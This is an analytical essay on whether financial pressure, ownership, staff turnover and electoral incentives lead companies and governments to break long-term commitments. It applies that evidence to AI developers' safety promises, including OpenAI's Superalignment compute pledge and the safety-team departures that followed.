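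Wardlaw told Insurance Journal (2016) that companies with cash-flow trouble often pay their debts "at the expense of softer claims", whose value is hard to measure or arrives only in the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates are worth substantially less. If injuries cause that loss, cutting safety hurts shareholders as well as workers, and the problem is partly that the losses come later, not only that they fall on workers.

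Lenders can add to the pressure. Most corporate loans have conditions, called covenants, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings, and a company that breaches one gives its lenders a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that injuries and illnesses increase after such breaches, and attributes the increase to lenders pushing for lower costs. Companies that breach covenants are usually in financial trouble already, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lenders from the effect of the trouble. In either case, the evidence is about financial distress rather than short planning horizons.

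Qiping Xu and Taehyun Kim found a similar result for pollution in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (2022). Companies that had trouble raising money released more toxic chemicals, and the effect was stronger where regulators and other outsiders watched them less closely.

Safety can also get worse when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. A single mine has little control over those prices, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of rich and poor mines. When prices rose, mines had more money for safety, but each hour spent on a safety check instead of digging also cost them more. Injuries and breaches of safety rules increased. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without making extra output more valuable.

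In the keep-or-break model, a boom increases K, the saving from breaking a promise, because speed becomes worth more. AI developers may face pressure from a boom and from financial strain at the same time. Anthropic's sales are growing very fast, which makes any delay expensive, and it needs them to keep growing to pay for its computing. Studies of companies in distress and in booms both suggest that such a company would be tempted to hurry, even if its leaders were patient.

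### Who owns the company

If the stock market shortens companies' horizons and leads them to cut safety, safety should improve when a company leaves it. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) studied 244 listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They found that injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 workers, or 11% to 15%, from the four years before each buyout to the four years after, relative to similar workplaces elsewhere.

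Injuries fell more after buyouts at companies that had many analysts, shareholders who traded often, or accounts that looked flattering. These might be signs of pressure for quick results, but Cohn and colleagues call any conclusion about short-termism speculative, because the same signs could indicate other things. Private equity owners also choose which companies to buy, and they are not especially patient, since they usually plan to sell within several years. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely, which could explain the improvement even if planning horizons did not change. Buyouts usually load a company with debt, and injuries fell less where the debt was heavier, as Cohn and Wardlaw's work would predict.

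*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) uses records of 4,257 American coal mines to compare the same mine before and after a listed company bought it or its owner joined the stock market. Coal output per hour rose by 13%. Safety violations also rose, mainly those that federal inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident, which increased by nearly 57%. There was no sign of an increase in the most dangerous violations. Deaths rose by an amount equal to about four times the average for the whole sample.

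The effect appeared only in years when the price of coal was falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders in a listed company can't easily tell whether poor results come from low prices or bad management, so managers are under pressure to prove themselves and take risks that will probably go unnoticed. A private owner who runs the mine knows the reason for poor results. This is consistent with the finding that metal mines became more dangerous when prices rose, because Gilje and Wittry measured the difference between listed and private ownership, not the effect of prices on all mines.

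The evidence of causation is fairly strong but not conclusive. Comparing each mine before and after its change of owner rules out differences in geology, and safety was not already getting worse before the change. But the changes of owner were not random, and a listed company may buy mines that it already intends to push harder.

When the government closed or moved an inspection office, leaving a mine further from its inspectors, violations rose at mines owned by listed companies but not at private ones. Disclosure also appears to improve safety. Gilje and Wittry cite a 2017 study by Christensen and colleagues, which found that safety improved and productivity fell after a US law required listed mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports.

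Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found in 2020 that independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to emit greenhouse gases or incur environmental penalties. Companies owned by private equity polluted about as much as listed ones. These findings are associations, but they suggest that being off the stock market is not enough to reduce pollution. Owners of independent private companies may be more patient, or may care more about their neighbours.

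### Why rare disasters are different

Most of this evidence is about injuries, which happen often enough to count. A manager whose safety cuts push injuries from 37 to 42 a year can see the increase within a year or two, and may pay for it in higher insurance premiums. The dangers that AI safety frameworks mainly address, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, are expected to be rare and very large.

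Suppose careful work keeps the chance of a disaster at one AI developer to 1% a year, and cutting that work doubles it to 2%. A developer that cuts the work still has a 90% chance of going five years without a disaster, compared with 95% if it doesn't. If five developers all cut it, there is a 60% chance that none of them has a disaster in five years. Managers who cut this work will usually appear to have been right, and outsiders can't use a clean record to tell a careful company from a careless one.

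Roe's problem of who pays is also worse for disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders bear at most a tenth of the cost. Even patient shareholders would have no financial reason to prevent the other nine-tenths.

Firms may take more care to prevent disasters than injuries, because a single catastrophe could destroy a company and a slightly higher injury rate will not. The people who run an AI developer might also be among the victims. In Gilje and Wittry's data, the difference between private and listed ownership appeared only at mines close to the owner's headquarters, where private owners were more likely to have ties to the miners' community. A global disaster would affect owners wherever they live. But as the racing models show, people who would suffer in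 a disaster may still take the risk if they expect a rival to take it anyway.

The injury studies probably understate how readily a company under pressure would cut work on rare dangers. The best evidence is from coal mines, where the extra violations risked accidents that inspectors thought unlikely. The comparison with AI is loose, because even a fatal mine accident is much smaller than the disasters that AI developers discuss, and miners' deaths are frequent enough for researchers to count.

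Some AI harms resemble injuries more than disasters. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or an agent deletes a customer's files, people complain, sue or change supplier, so even a developer in a hurry has good reason to keep fixing the failures that customers see every day. But if it behaves like the listed mine owners, it will spend less time testing for dangers that may never appear. Budish and colleagues' cancer research found that companies did invest in slow projects where regulators accepted an early measure of success, which suggests one way to make such cuts less attractive. For AI safety, the equivalent would be a test result that outsiders trust as a sign of lower risk, long before anyone could know whether a disaster had been avoided.

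## Whether turnover of executives and staff breaks a company's promises

In the keep-or-break model, a decision-maker who expects to leave soon will break a promise for a smaller saving than someone who expects to stay would. Turnover could therefore badly weaken a company's promises if people leave sooner when technology moves fast and if promises lapse after they leave.

Researchers have counted chief executives' departures for decades, but they know much less about departures among the engineers and managers who carry out a company's promises. At AI developers, those employees may matter more than the chief executive.

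### How long chief executives stay

Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed*, tracked large American companies from 1992 to 2005. Each year 14.9% of the chief executives left, which implies an average stay of less than seven years. From 1998 the rate was 16.5%, which implies an average stay of just over six years. In the version published in 2012, they added two years of data and found a rate of 15.8% for the whole period.

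These rates are higher than earlier studies found for previous decades, and they cover the years when the internet spread through business. But Kaplan and Minton attribute the increase to boards reacting faster to poor performance. The increase is also too small to matter much in the keep-or-break model, where raising the yearly chance of leaving from 14.9% to 16.5% lowers the largest saving resisted only from 4.2 to 3.8.

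Companies replaced nearly one in nine chief executives in 2025, the highest rate since the financial crisis, according to data from the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates cited in *CEOs of Major Companies Are Being Replaced at a Record Pace* (Small, 2026). That rate, about 11% a year, is well below Kaplan and Minton's figures, although they also counted chief executives who lost their jobs in takeovers and bankruptcies.

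A broader American count of chief executive exits, which includes private companies and non-profits, fell in the same year. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *CEO Turnover Ticks Up to End the Year* (2026) reports 2,032 exits, down 9% from 2,221 in 2024, though exits at public companies set a record. The firm's *June CEO exits ease to 138* (2026) reports 920 exits in the first half of 2026, 26% fewer than a year earlier. Worldwide, companies announced fewer chief executive departures than in any first half since 2018, according to the German press release *Trotz wachsender globaler Unsicherheit* (2026).

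AI was improving very quickly during those months, so if fast technology drove out chief executives, the counts should have risen, unless the effect takes years to appear. Boards may instead react to uncertainty by seeking experienced leaders. O'Kelley, Sanderson and Combe (2026), in *Global CEO Turnover Index*, report that 41% of new chief executives at S&P 500 companies in early 2026 had already run a listed company, up from 9% two years before.

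Some executives have named AI as a reason for leaving. Doug McMillon, who stepped down as head of Walmart in January 2026, said that his successor was uniquely able to lead the company through an AI-driven transformation, according to Fortune (2026). The same article gives more ordinary explanations for the wider turnover, such as a backlog of departures from the pandemic and boards with fewer former chief executives on them. Nobody can tell from public statements how many departures AI caused. In a tally for 2024 published by Fortune (2024), the two most common explanations were "stepped down" (551) and "no reason given" (496).

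Executives just below the top may be less secure. Turnover of finance chiefs reached a seven-year high in 2025, according to Small. Dunham (2026), in *Nearly 60% of CEOs plan to replace a senior leader*, reports a survey in which that share planned to do so within six months. Dunham also cites experts who say that such turnover is normal but that uncertainty about AI has raised the stakes. But if each chief executive planning a replacement made one in a team of ten, a team member's chance of losing the job would be about 12% a year, roughly the rate for chief executives themselves.

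### Whether leaders wear out faster in fast industries

Henderson, Miller and Hambrick (2006) asked how quickly chief executives become obsolete. They reasoned that experience helps a leader only if what worked this year will still work in a few years. They followed 98 chief executives in the stable branded food industry and 228 in the fast-moving computer industry.

Food companies performed better the longer their chief executive stayed, and performance fell only under the few who had served more than 10 to 15 years. Computer companies performed best under a new chief executive, and their performance declined steadily after that. The researchers think the computer executives' understanding of their business went out of date faster than they could learn.

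Boards tend to keep leaders who do well. Olson (2015), in *CEO-Firm Match Quality and Firm Performance*, found that chief executives whose companies had higher share returns went on to stay longer. That should make long-serving executives look good in any industry, which makes the decline in computers more striking. But if computer firms tend to be ahead of their rivals when they appoint a leader, the decline may only reflect rivals catching up. The study also compared only two industries.

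Henderson and his co-authors measured performance, not whether anyone kept a promise. If they are right, boards in fast-moving industries have good reason to change leaders often, and promises will pass more often to people who did not make them. A successor might drop a promise out of indifference, or because they understand the technology better than the person who made the promise.

### What people do when they expect to leave

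Most of the evidence that executives plan less far ahead when they are about to leave comes from research budgets. In 1991 Dechow and Sloan reported that chief executives in research-heavy industries spent less on research in their final years in office. Research is tempting to cut because a company must subtract its full cost from profit at once, while it spreads the cost of a building over decades. Dechow and Sloan found no matching cut in buildings and equipment, and no sign that the companies were doing badly. Chief executives who owned more shares cut research less, as the keep-or-break model would predict for someone whose stake outlasts the job.

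In a 1993 paper, Murphy and Zimmerman examined research, advertising and capital spending around changes of chief executive. They concluded that poor results, rather than executives' short horizons, explained most of the cuts. A company that is doing badly tends to save money and replace its leader, so research spending may fall before a departure even if the departing executive cares about the long term.

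Experiments avoid that problem, because the researchers decide who can leave. In 1994 Mannix and Loewenstein reported experiments in which people played managers who divided their effort between short-term and long-term profits. Players who could move between firms put less effort into long-term profits. The stakes were small, though, and a real manager who neglects the future may damage their own career.

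AI researchers change employers easily. At least seven left OpenAI for Meta's superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a blog history of the company. AI researchers are therefore more like Mannix and Loewenstein's mobile players than like chief executives nearing retirement.

None of these studies covered promises. Cutting a research budget, like breaking a safety promise, gives up a later benefit to save money now, but it doesn't break a commitment to anyone. The best-documented case of a company failing to keep a promise and losing the people responsible for it is OpenAI.

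### OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the problem in four years and dedicated computing power to it, "20% of the compute we've secured to date". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as calling this "not a small amount".

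The team published research, including a paper that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it never got the computing power it expected. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that the team drew on the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and received far less than 20%. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

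In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned within days. Sutskever lost his board seat, never came back to work, and formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its remaining staff, about 25 people, ten months into a four-year pledge.

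The pledge was vague from the start. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. If most of it was due in the last year, receiving almost nothing by May 2024 would not prove a breach.

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge exactly, growth would also have shrunk the share of its computing that went to safety. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing in July 2023, enough for 25 a year over four years. The pledge would then have been 20 units, or 5 a year. If the company kept buying and doubled its use every year, from 25 units to 50, 100 and 200, those 5 units would be 20% of its computing in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth. Safety would have received about 5% of the total over the four years.

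In the summer of 2024, a group of senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, asking whether it would honour its computing pledge. OpenAI replied that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, and that it was still keeping it. That August, according to NDTV, Altman described the pledge as allocating at least 20% of computing "to safety efforts across the entire company".

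In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many teams to contribute, which gives the company some support. However, it dedicated the computing to the alignment of superintelligence and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate. Under Altman's version, that work counted. His version also dropped the words "secured to date", so read literally it promised a share of all OpenAI's computing, a much larger amount. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has kept either version unless it publishes how it divides its computing. The original four years run until July 2027, so the company can still say that it has time.

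If a company calls a team its main bet, refuses the team's requests, closes it and then widens the definition of the work, it has broken its promise as most readers would have understood it. OpenAI's defence of the closure itself is stronger. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes suggested that safety researchers might do better inside the wider research group than "cloistered" in their own, but granted that critics had good reason for doubt.

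### Whether the departures or the breach came first

By every account, OpenAI was refusing the team's requests months before Leike resigned, so the team's resignations cannot have caused the first refusals. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed".

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to computing power got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, but one said that the team had been short of it from the beginning. If that source is right, turnover did not contribute to the original breach.

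If the five are right, turnover mattered, but only if the term covers more than resignations. Sutskever was still an employee after November, so a list of resignations would not show his loss until May, but the team had already lost the one person with enough standing inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its chips. The keep-or-break model doesn't describe this mechanism, because it assumes that people who expect to leave stop caring about later consequences. Leike and Sutskever cared a great deal and lost the argument. The people who refused the requests were not about to leave either, and Altman, who had the final say, was away for only a few days.

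The pledge depended on Sutskever's influence because nobody outside OpenAI could demand the chips, whereas a law or contract would not have needed an ally. The loss of that ally exposed this weakness, which the enforcement view predicts.

The leaders' departure probably made the breach harder to reverse, because OpenAI closed the team within days and nobody of Sutskever's rank was left to ask for the computing power back. But the public also learned of the breach through the departures. Leike could criticise the company openly only after he had resigned, and Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously, some because they feared losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing the paperwork.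 In the keep-or-break model, a company has no incentive to keep a promise if outsiders cannot see it broken, so an agreement that silences departing staff weakens every other promise the company makes.

A cleaner test would be a case where a promise's main defender left for an unrelated reason, such as illness. If the promise lapsed soon afterwards, the departure would probably be the cause. Researchers who study chief executives sometimes use sudden deaths this way, but safety teams are too few and too new to provide many such cases.

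### Safety staff since 2024

The closest thing to a count of safety staff is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By August, he said, about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and could not speak for everyone who left. He also acknowledged that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and that others still worked on the safety of current models.

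The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that two-year retention among all staff was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to losing about 18% of staff each year. If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, OpenAI's AGI safety staff left much faster, with nearly half leaving over about eight months in 2024.

OpenAI has also kept reorganising the teams. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 to work outside the company. NeuronFeed reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on the same subject, testified in court in 2026 that she had left after OpenAI disbanded her team. She also testified that OpenAI had changed from a research organisation to something "more like a product-focused organization". In February 2026 the company closed its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua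 Achiam, the new title of chief futurist.

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, the second time in under two years that it had made safety report to a research leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places the exit after the reorganisation in one passage and before it in another, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish the order. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several former OpenAI staff had already gone to Anthropic. Their knowledge stays in the industry, but Anthropic has no duty to keep OpenAI's promises.

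People have left Anthropic as well. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers resigned from both companies in the same week of February. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk that AI could cause human extinction, and that public attention to that risk surged.

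Resignations make news more often than new hires do, so news reports of resignations do not show that safety teams are shrinking. Some people leave for better pay, and others because they think the company has already broken a promise. If the second group is large, a wave of resignations from a safety team is better evidence that the company has stopped supporting the team's work than that it will stop later. Researchers could investigate by recording how many people joined and left each safety team, which the companies know, and what the company had promised at the time.

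### Founders who stayed and changed their promises

OpenAI's history is evidence against turnover being the main reason that companies' promises fail. Altman co-founded the company in 2015 and still runs it. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, and that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. The non-profit that once owned the whole enterprise now has a 26% stake. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told a court in May 2026 that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. He rejected Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had tried to "steal a charity".

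Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, although its founders still run the company. OpenAI is a less clear example of a company changing its promises under the same leaders, because its chief executive stayed but many others who had shaped its early promises left, including co-founders Sutskever and John Schulman.

A leader's long service may even make a promise easier to change. A hired chief executive who rewrites a founder's promise risks being accused of betraying the company, whereas a founder can claim to know what the promise meant. But a founder who breaks a promise cannot blame a predecessor. Two companies are too few to show which effect is stronger.

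Most research on tenure is about hired managers and may not apply to founders. *CEO Tenure, Performance and Turnover in S&P 500 Companies* found that chief executives with large personal shareholdings have different patterns of tenure from those with small ones. At a company that its founders still run, turnover of chief executives is a poor guide to whether a safety promise will last. The departures of people who argue for the promise inside the company matter more. A company could depend less on them by attaching the promise to a post with its own budget. Had OpenAI done this with the computing power it promised its Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever's successor would have inherited it.

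## Whether governments plan less far ahead in unstable times

A new official, such as a finance minister, usually inherits the predecessor's budget and duties. But elected leaders know roughly when they may lose their jobs. *Fiscal Deficits and Executive Planning Horizons* (Seiferling, 2019) reports that about 51% of elections in 83 countries between 1980 and 2012 ended in a change of government. In a country that votes every four years, that is equivalent to a 16% chance of leaving each year, close to the rate Kaplan and Minton found for chief executives of large American companies. In the keep-or-break model, such a leader would keep a commitment only if breaking it saved no more than 3.9.

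A government's risk of leaving office also changes over its term. Just after an election it can usually expect several years in power, but in the last months before the next one it may have an even chance of leaving. If governments plan less far ahead when they expect to leave soon, the effect should be strongest late in the term.

### Borrowing against a successor

An outgoing government can borrow to pay for what its supporters want now and leave the repayment to its successor. It may do this because it neglects the future, or because it wants to constrain its successor. Alesina and Tabellini showed in a model that a party expecting to lose may borrow so that its opponents have less to spend on things the party dislikes. In a similar model by Persson and Svensson, a conservative government runs a deficit to limit spending by a freer-spending successor. In both models, leaders harm the public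 finances because they are planning for the years after they leave office.

A government may also borrow to win votes. In that case, deficits should be largest when the race is close, whereas a government that borrows so that its successor has to repay the debt should run its largest deficits when it is sure to lose.

Seiferling tested both predictions on the budgets of 79 countries between 1980 and 2012, comparing each country with itself in other years. Nobody can observe how likely a government thinks it is to lose, so he estimated it from the size of the governing party's lead and how far votes had swung at earlier elections. He found that governments certain to lose ran larger deficits than governments certain to stay, by 0.64% to 1.05% of GDP, with main estimates of 0.75% and 0.86%. In a $1 trillion economy, the main estimates amount to roughly $8 billion of extra borrowing a year.

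When Seiferling allowed for a curved relationship, deficits in one of his two versions were largest when the government's chance of losing was about 48%. On that curve, a government in a close race borrows about 0.7% of GDP more than one that is sure to stay, and a government that is sure to lose borrows slightly less than one that is sure to stay. The straight line instead implies that a government that is sure to lose borrows more. Seiferling considers the straight line more robust, but his results do not rule out that governments in close races borrow to buy votes.

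His measure of risk is also rough. A finer measure, built from results in each electoral district, was available for 21 countries, and with it the effect could easily have been chance. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.28). The evidence that governments borrow more when they expect to lose an election is suggestive, and it concerns electoral risk, not technology.

Countries with a balanced-budget rule ran deficits about 0.75% of GDP smaller, nearly enough to offset the effect of a government being certain to lose office. The rule did not detectably change how strongly governments responded to the risk of losing. It seems to have restrained all governments about equally, as the enforcement view would predict for a good commitment device. However, governments may adopt such rules when they already intend to borrow less.

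### How uncertainty could make politicians less short-sighted

Bonfiglioli and Gancia (2013) conclude in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia* that an unpredictable economy can make politicians invest more in the future.

In the model, nobody, including the politician, knows how able the politician is. The politician decides how hard to work and how much to invest in policies that cost money now and pay off after the next election. Voters see only how well the country did this term, which rises with the politician's ability, effort and luck and falls with the money invested. They re-elect the politician if the result is at least as good as they would expect from someone of average ability.

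Each unit of investment makes the result a little worse, so the politician looks less able and is less likely to win. The politician therefore invests too little. Voters expect this and allow for it, so the politician still wins half the time. But the politician doesn't invest more, because investing more than voters expected would look incompetent.

If the economy becomes more volatile, luck explains more of the result and voters learn less from it. A slightly worse result then hurts the politician's chance of re-election less, so the politician risks less by investing.

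The size of the effect depends on c, the value the politician places on another term, and σ, the spread in results that ability and luck produce together. Leaving out discounting, the politician keeps investing until the last unit brings a return of

1 + c/(σ√(2π)).

The public would want every unit of investment that returns at least its cost of 1. Suppose c is 2.5. When σ is 1, the politician turns down every investment that returns less than 2.00. Doubling σ lowers that threshold to 1.50, and doubling it again lowers it to 1.25.

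Uncertainty also makes hard work less likely to win votes, so politicians work less. If the extra uncertainty comes from luck, voters re-elect more politicians who were merely lucky. Bonfiglioli and Gancia conclude that uncertainty may leave the public better or worse off.

They tested the idea on the budgets of 20 rich countries between 1975 and 2000, measuring uncertainty by the swings in national output over the previous five years. When that measure rose by one percentage point from its average of 1.85, the deficit afterwards was about 0.35% of GDP lower. For the average country, this turned a small yearly increase in the deficit into a small fall. The link remained after they allowed for economic growth and episodes of very large deficits.

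A shrinking deficit may not mean that a government is looking further ahead, though. Nervous lenders can force cuts after a volatile period. Governments may also cut the spending the model is about, so a government could borrow less while also investing less in the future. *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024) cites work by Jacques which found that, in rich countries, cutting deficits went with a smaller share of spending on infrastructure and research, while education and childcare held up better.

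The findings of Seiferling and of Bonfiglioli and Gancia can both be true because they concern different kinds of instability. Seiferling measured how likely a government was to lose office. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, the chance of losing is always one half, but the effect of the government's own choices on that chance varies.

The model also predicts that leaders who cannot run again will invest more, since they have no votes to lose, whereas the keep-or-break model predicts that they will care less about later benefits. A study by Besley and Case of American governors between 1950 and 1986, which Seiferling cites, found that those barred by law from running again raised taxes and spent about $15 more per person. This comparison is cleaner than most because the law, not the governor's popularity, decided who had to leave. But it doesn't settle which prediction is right, because a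 governor who raises taxes without fear of voters may be wasting the money or doing something unpopular but useful.

### When governments do invest for the long term

Governments with short terms have created pension systems that take decades to pay out. In *Governing for the long term*, Jacobs (2011) studied how Germany, Britain, the United States and Canada made pension decisions between 1889 and 2001. A government can tax workers just enough to pay this year's pensioners, or tax them more and save the rest for later. Jacobs argues that a government must overcome three obstacles to save: the risk that voters will punish it, the difficulty of predicting effects decades away, and interest groups' preference for shifting costs onto others.

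American pension reform met these conditions in 1983, when the main pension fund was months from running out. Jacobs titles the chapter on that episode "Investment as last resort". Among other changes, Congress gradually raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. The increase started with people born in 1938, who were then about 45, and reached 67 for people born in 1960 or later. Congress has kept that schedule for 43 years, under seven presidents.

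Ogami's review of 57 studies looks for conditions that make long-term decisions more likely. An upcoming election is a weaker obstacle than many writers assume. Democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, and a study of 125 countries found fewer new environmental rules in the year before an election. But members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to vote for environmental measures before an election, and Canadian local politicians were no less willing to invest in infrastructure as an election approached.

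How safe politicians feel seems to matter more. Jacobs found that governments at little risk of losing elections were more willing to impose costs now to fund later pensions, and rich countries with less electoral competition have higher petrol taxes. But House Republicans who had won narrowly were more likely to support environmental laws at election time, probably to attract voters.

Sharing power can reassure the people who bear the early costs. Ogami cites Lindvall's argument that a party is more willing to accept a sacrifice now if it expects to stay in government or keep a veto, because its opponents then cannot easily take away its share of the later benefits. In a Swedish study, local politicians saw less conflict between long-term investment and winning votes when they thought their successors were unlikely to reverse the investment. On this evidence, a government's willingness to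 plan ahead depends partly on how credible its promises are. This reverses the causal order in the view that governments break promises because their horizons are short.

Compensating people who lose from a policy helps win their support. American legislators from districts with many jobs in carbon-intensive industries tend to vote against carbon taxes, but they are more likely to support them where unemployment benefits are generous. Jacobs found that interest groups accept a costly pension reform when it will benefit their members in the long run and rival groups are strong enough to resist paying for it instead.

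Politicians also need voters to notice the problem. In one American experiment, researchers told local officials about news coverage of failing infrastructure. Officials who had faced an opponent at the last election became more willing to raise fees to repair it. Voters' impatience may be a smaller obstacle than their doubts about whether a policy will deliver. Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans opposed investing in pensions mainly because the policy was complicated and they distrusted the government to carry it out. In a later experiment, people were more willing to pay higher taxes if rules made it hard to spend the money on anything else. But Finns in another experiment accepted policies that would pay off in five to ten years, while their support dropped sharply for benefits 20 to 30 years away, whether or not they trusted politicians.

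Rules against rare AI disasters do badly on several of these conditions. They are hard to explain, and voters can't see the disasters they prevent, whereas pensioners receive a pension and can vote for the party that protected it.

### How long laws and programmes last

A government's long-term promise lasts only if its successors leave it alone. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed every American federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often ended or restructured them, although many observers had assumed that such programmes never die. Congress was most likely to end, change or cut a programme when its party make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that had created it.

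Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, asked why Congress amends some major laws soon after passing them and leaves others untouched. Laws were less durable if they passed under divided government (when the president's party did not control both chambers) or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Unified coalitions could write laws that protected their policies from later change. Court rulings and later elections also affected how durable laws were.

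This seems to contradict Lindvall, who expects shared power to make long-term policy safer. The difference may be that in a country with regular coalitions, the parties to a bargain often return to government and can defend it. An American compromise between a president and a hostile Congress loses that protection as soon as one party wins both the presidency and Congress. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* reports that major repeals between 1877 and 2012 became more frequent when a united majority took power after a long time in the minority, which fits this explanation. Maltzman and Shipan also counted every amendment, including those that strengthened a law, so some of the laws they classed as less durable may have become stronger commitments.

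Government agencies may be most at risk of closure a few years after their creation. The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue instead that politicians wait before closing an agency, because closure is hard to undo and they need time to learn how well the agency works. The risk should therefore start low, rise as politicians learn, and fall again for agencies that survive. If they are right, a new agency's survival in its first years is poor evidence that it is secure.

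Some policies last much longer than the governments that made them. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, a summary of research on American state referendums, estimates that a policy's half-life is about 50 years, and that a policy is much less likely to be lost after its first few decades. Effective altruism groups, which look for the most cost-effective ways to do good, usually assume that a successful campaign keeps a policy in place for only about five extra years.

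Referendum results may be unusually durable. In California, for example, legislators generally can't change a law that voters proposed and passed unless voters approve the change. Policies didn't last quite as long when public interest in them was likely to grow after the vote. This may be a problem for AI rules, because AI has been attracting more attention every year.

### When the officials change

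A law can stay in force while the people who carry it out keep leaving. Brazilian mayors control many local jobs. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares Brazilian towns where the governing party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Luck decides many such elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

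Towns where a new party took power replaced more staff at every level, from managers down. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party. Test scores in town-run schools fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Scores in local schools that the mayor did not control stayed the same, which is good evidence that replacing staff caused the decline. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results.

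In *Turnover*, Toral (2024) argues that mayors who have lost an election also reshuffle staff and disrupt services before their terms end. This is close to what the keep-or-break model predicts of people about to leave office, although these mayors may also be rewarding allies while they can.

British officials keep their jobs when the government changes, but they often move between posts. The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* reports that relatively few leave the service, but that moves within it are frequent enough to harm major projects and weaken institutional memory. About a third of senior civil servants left or changed roles in 2022–23, according to estimates in Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to move, about one in five would still be in the same role after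 four years.

The measured cost of staff turnover in the civil service is modest. The Institute for Government's *Moving on* (2019) estimated it at up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity, or less than £200 for each of the roughly 445,000 civil servants at the time. The institute thinks the indirect costs are larger. It says changes of leadership contributed to the problems of Universal Credit, a project to merge six welfare benefits into one, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay and expense they caused.

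Much of this movement is due to pay rules that give officials few raises for staying in a post. *Moving On*, a brief from Ireland's Institute of Public Administration, calls this the largest obstacle to a more stable workforce. The problem is much older than AI. Sasse, in *First degree churn*, quotes a 1968 report in which Lord Fulton complained that key officials rarely stayed in one job longer than two or three years. Markson (2026) also reports in *Civil Service Statistics* that overall staff turnover fell to a five-year low in the year to spring 2026, when AI was improving very quickly, even though four times as many people left through voluntary redundancy schemes as the year before.

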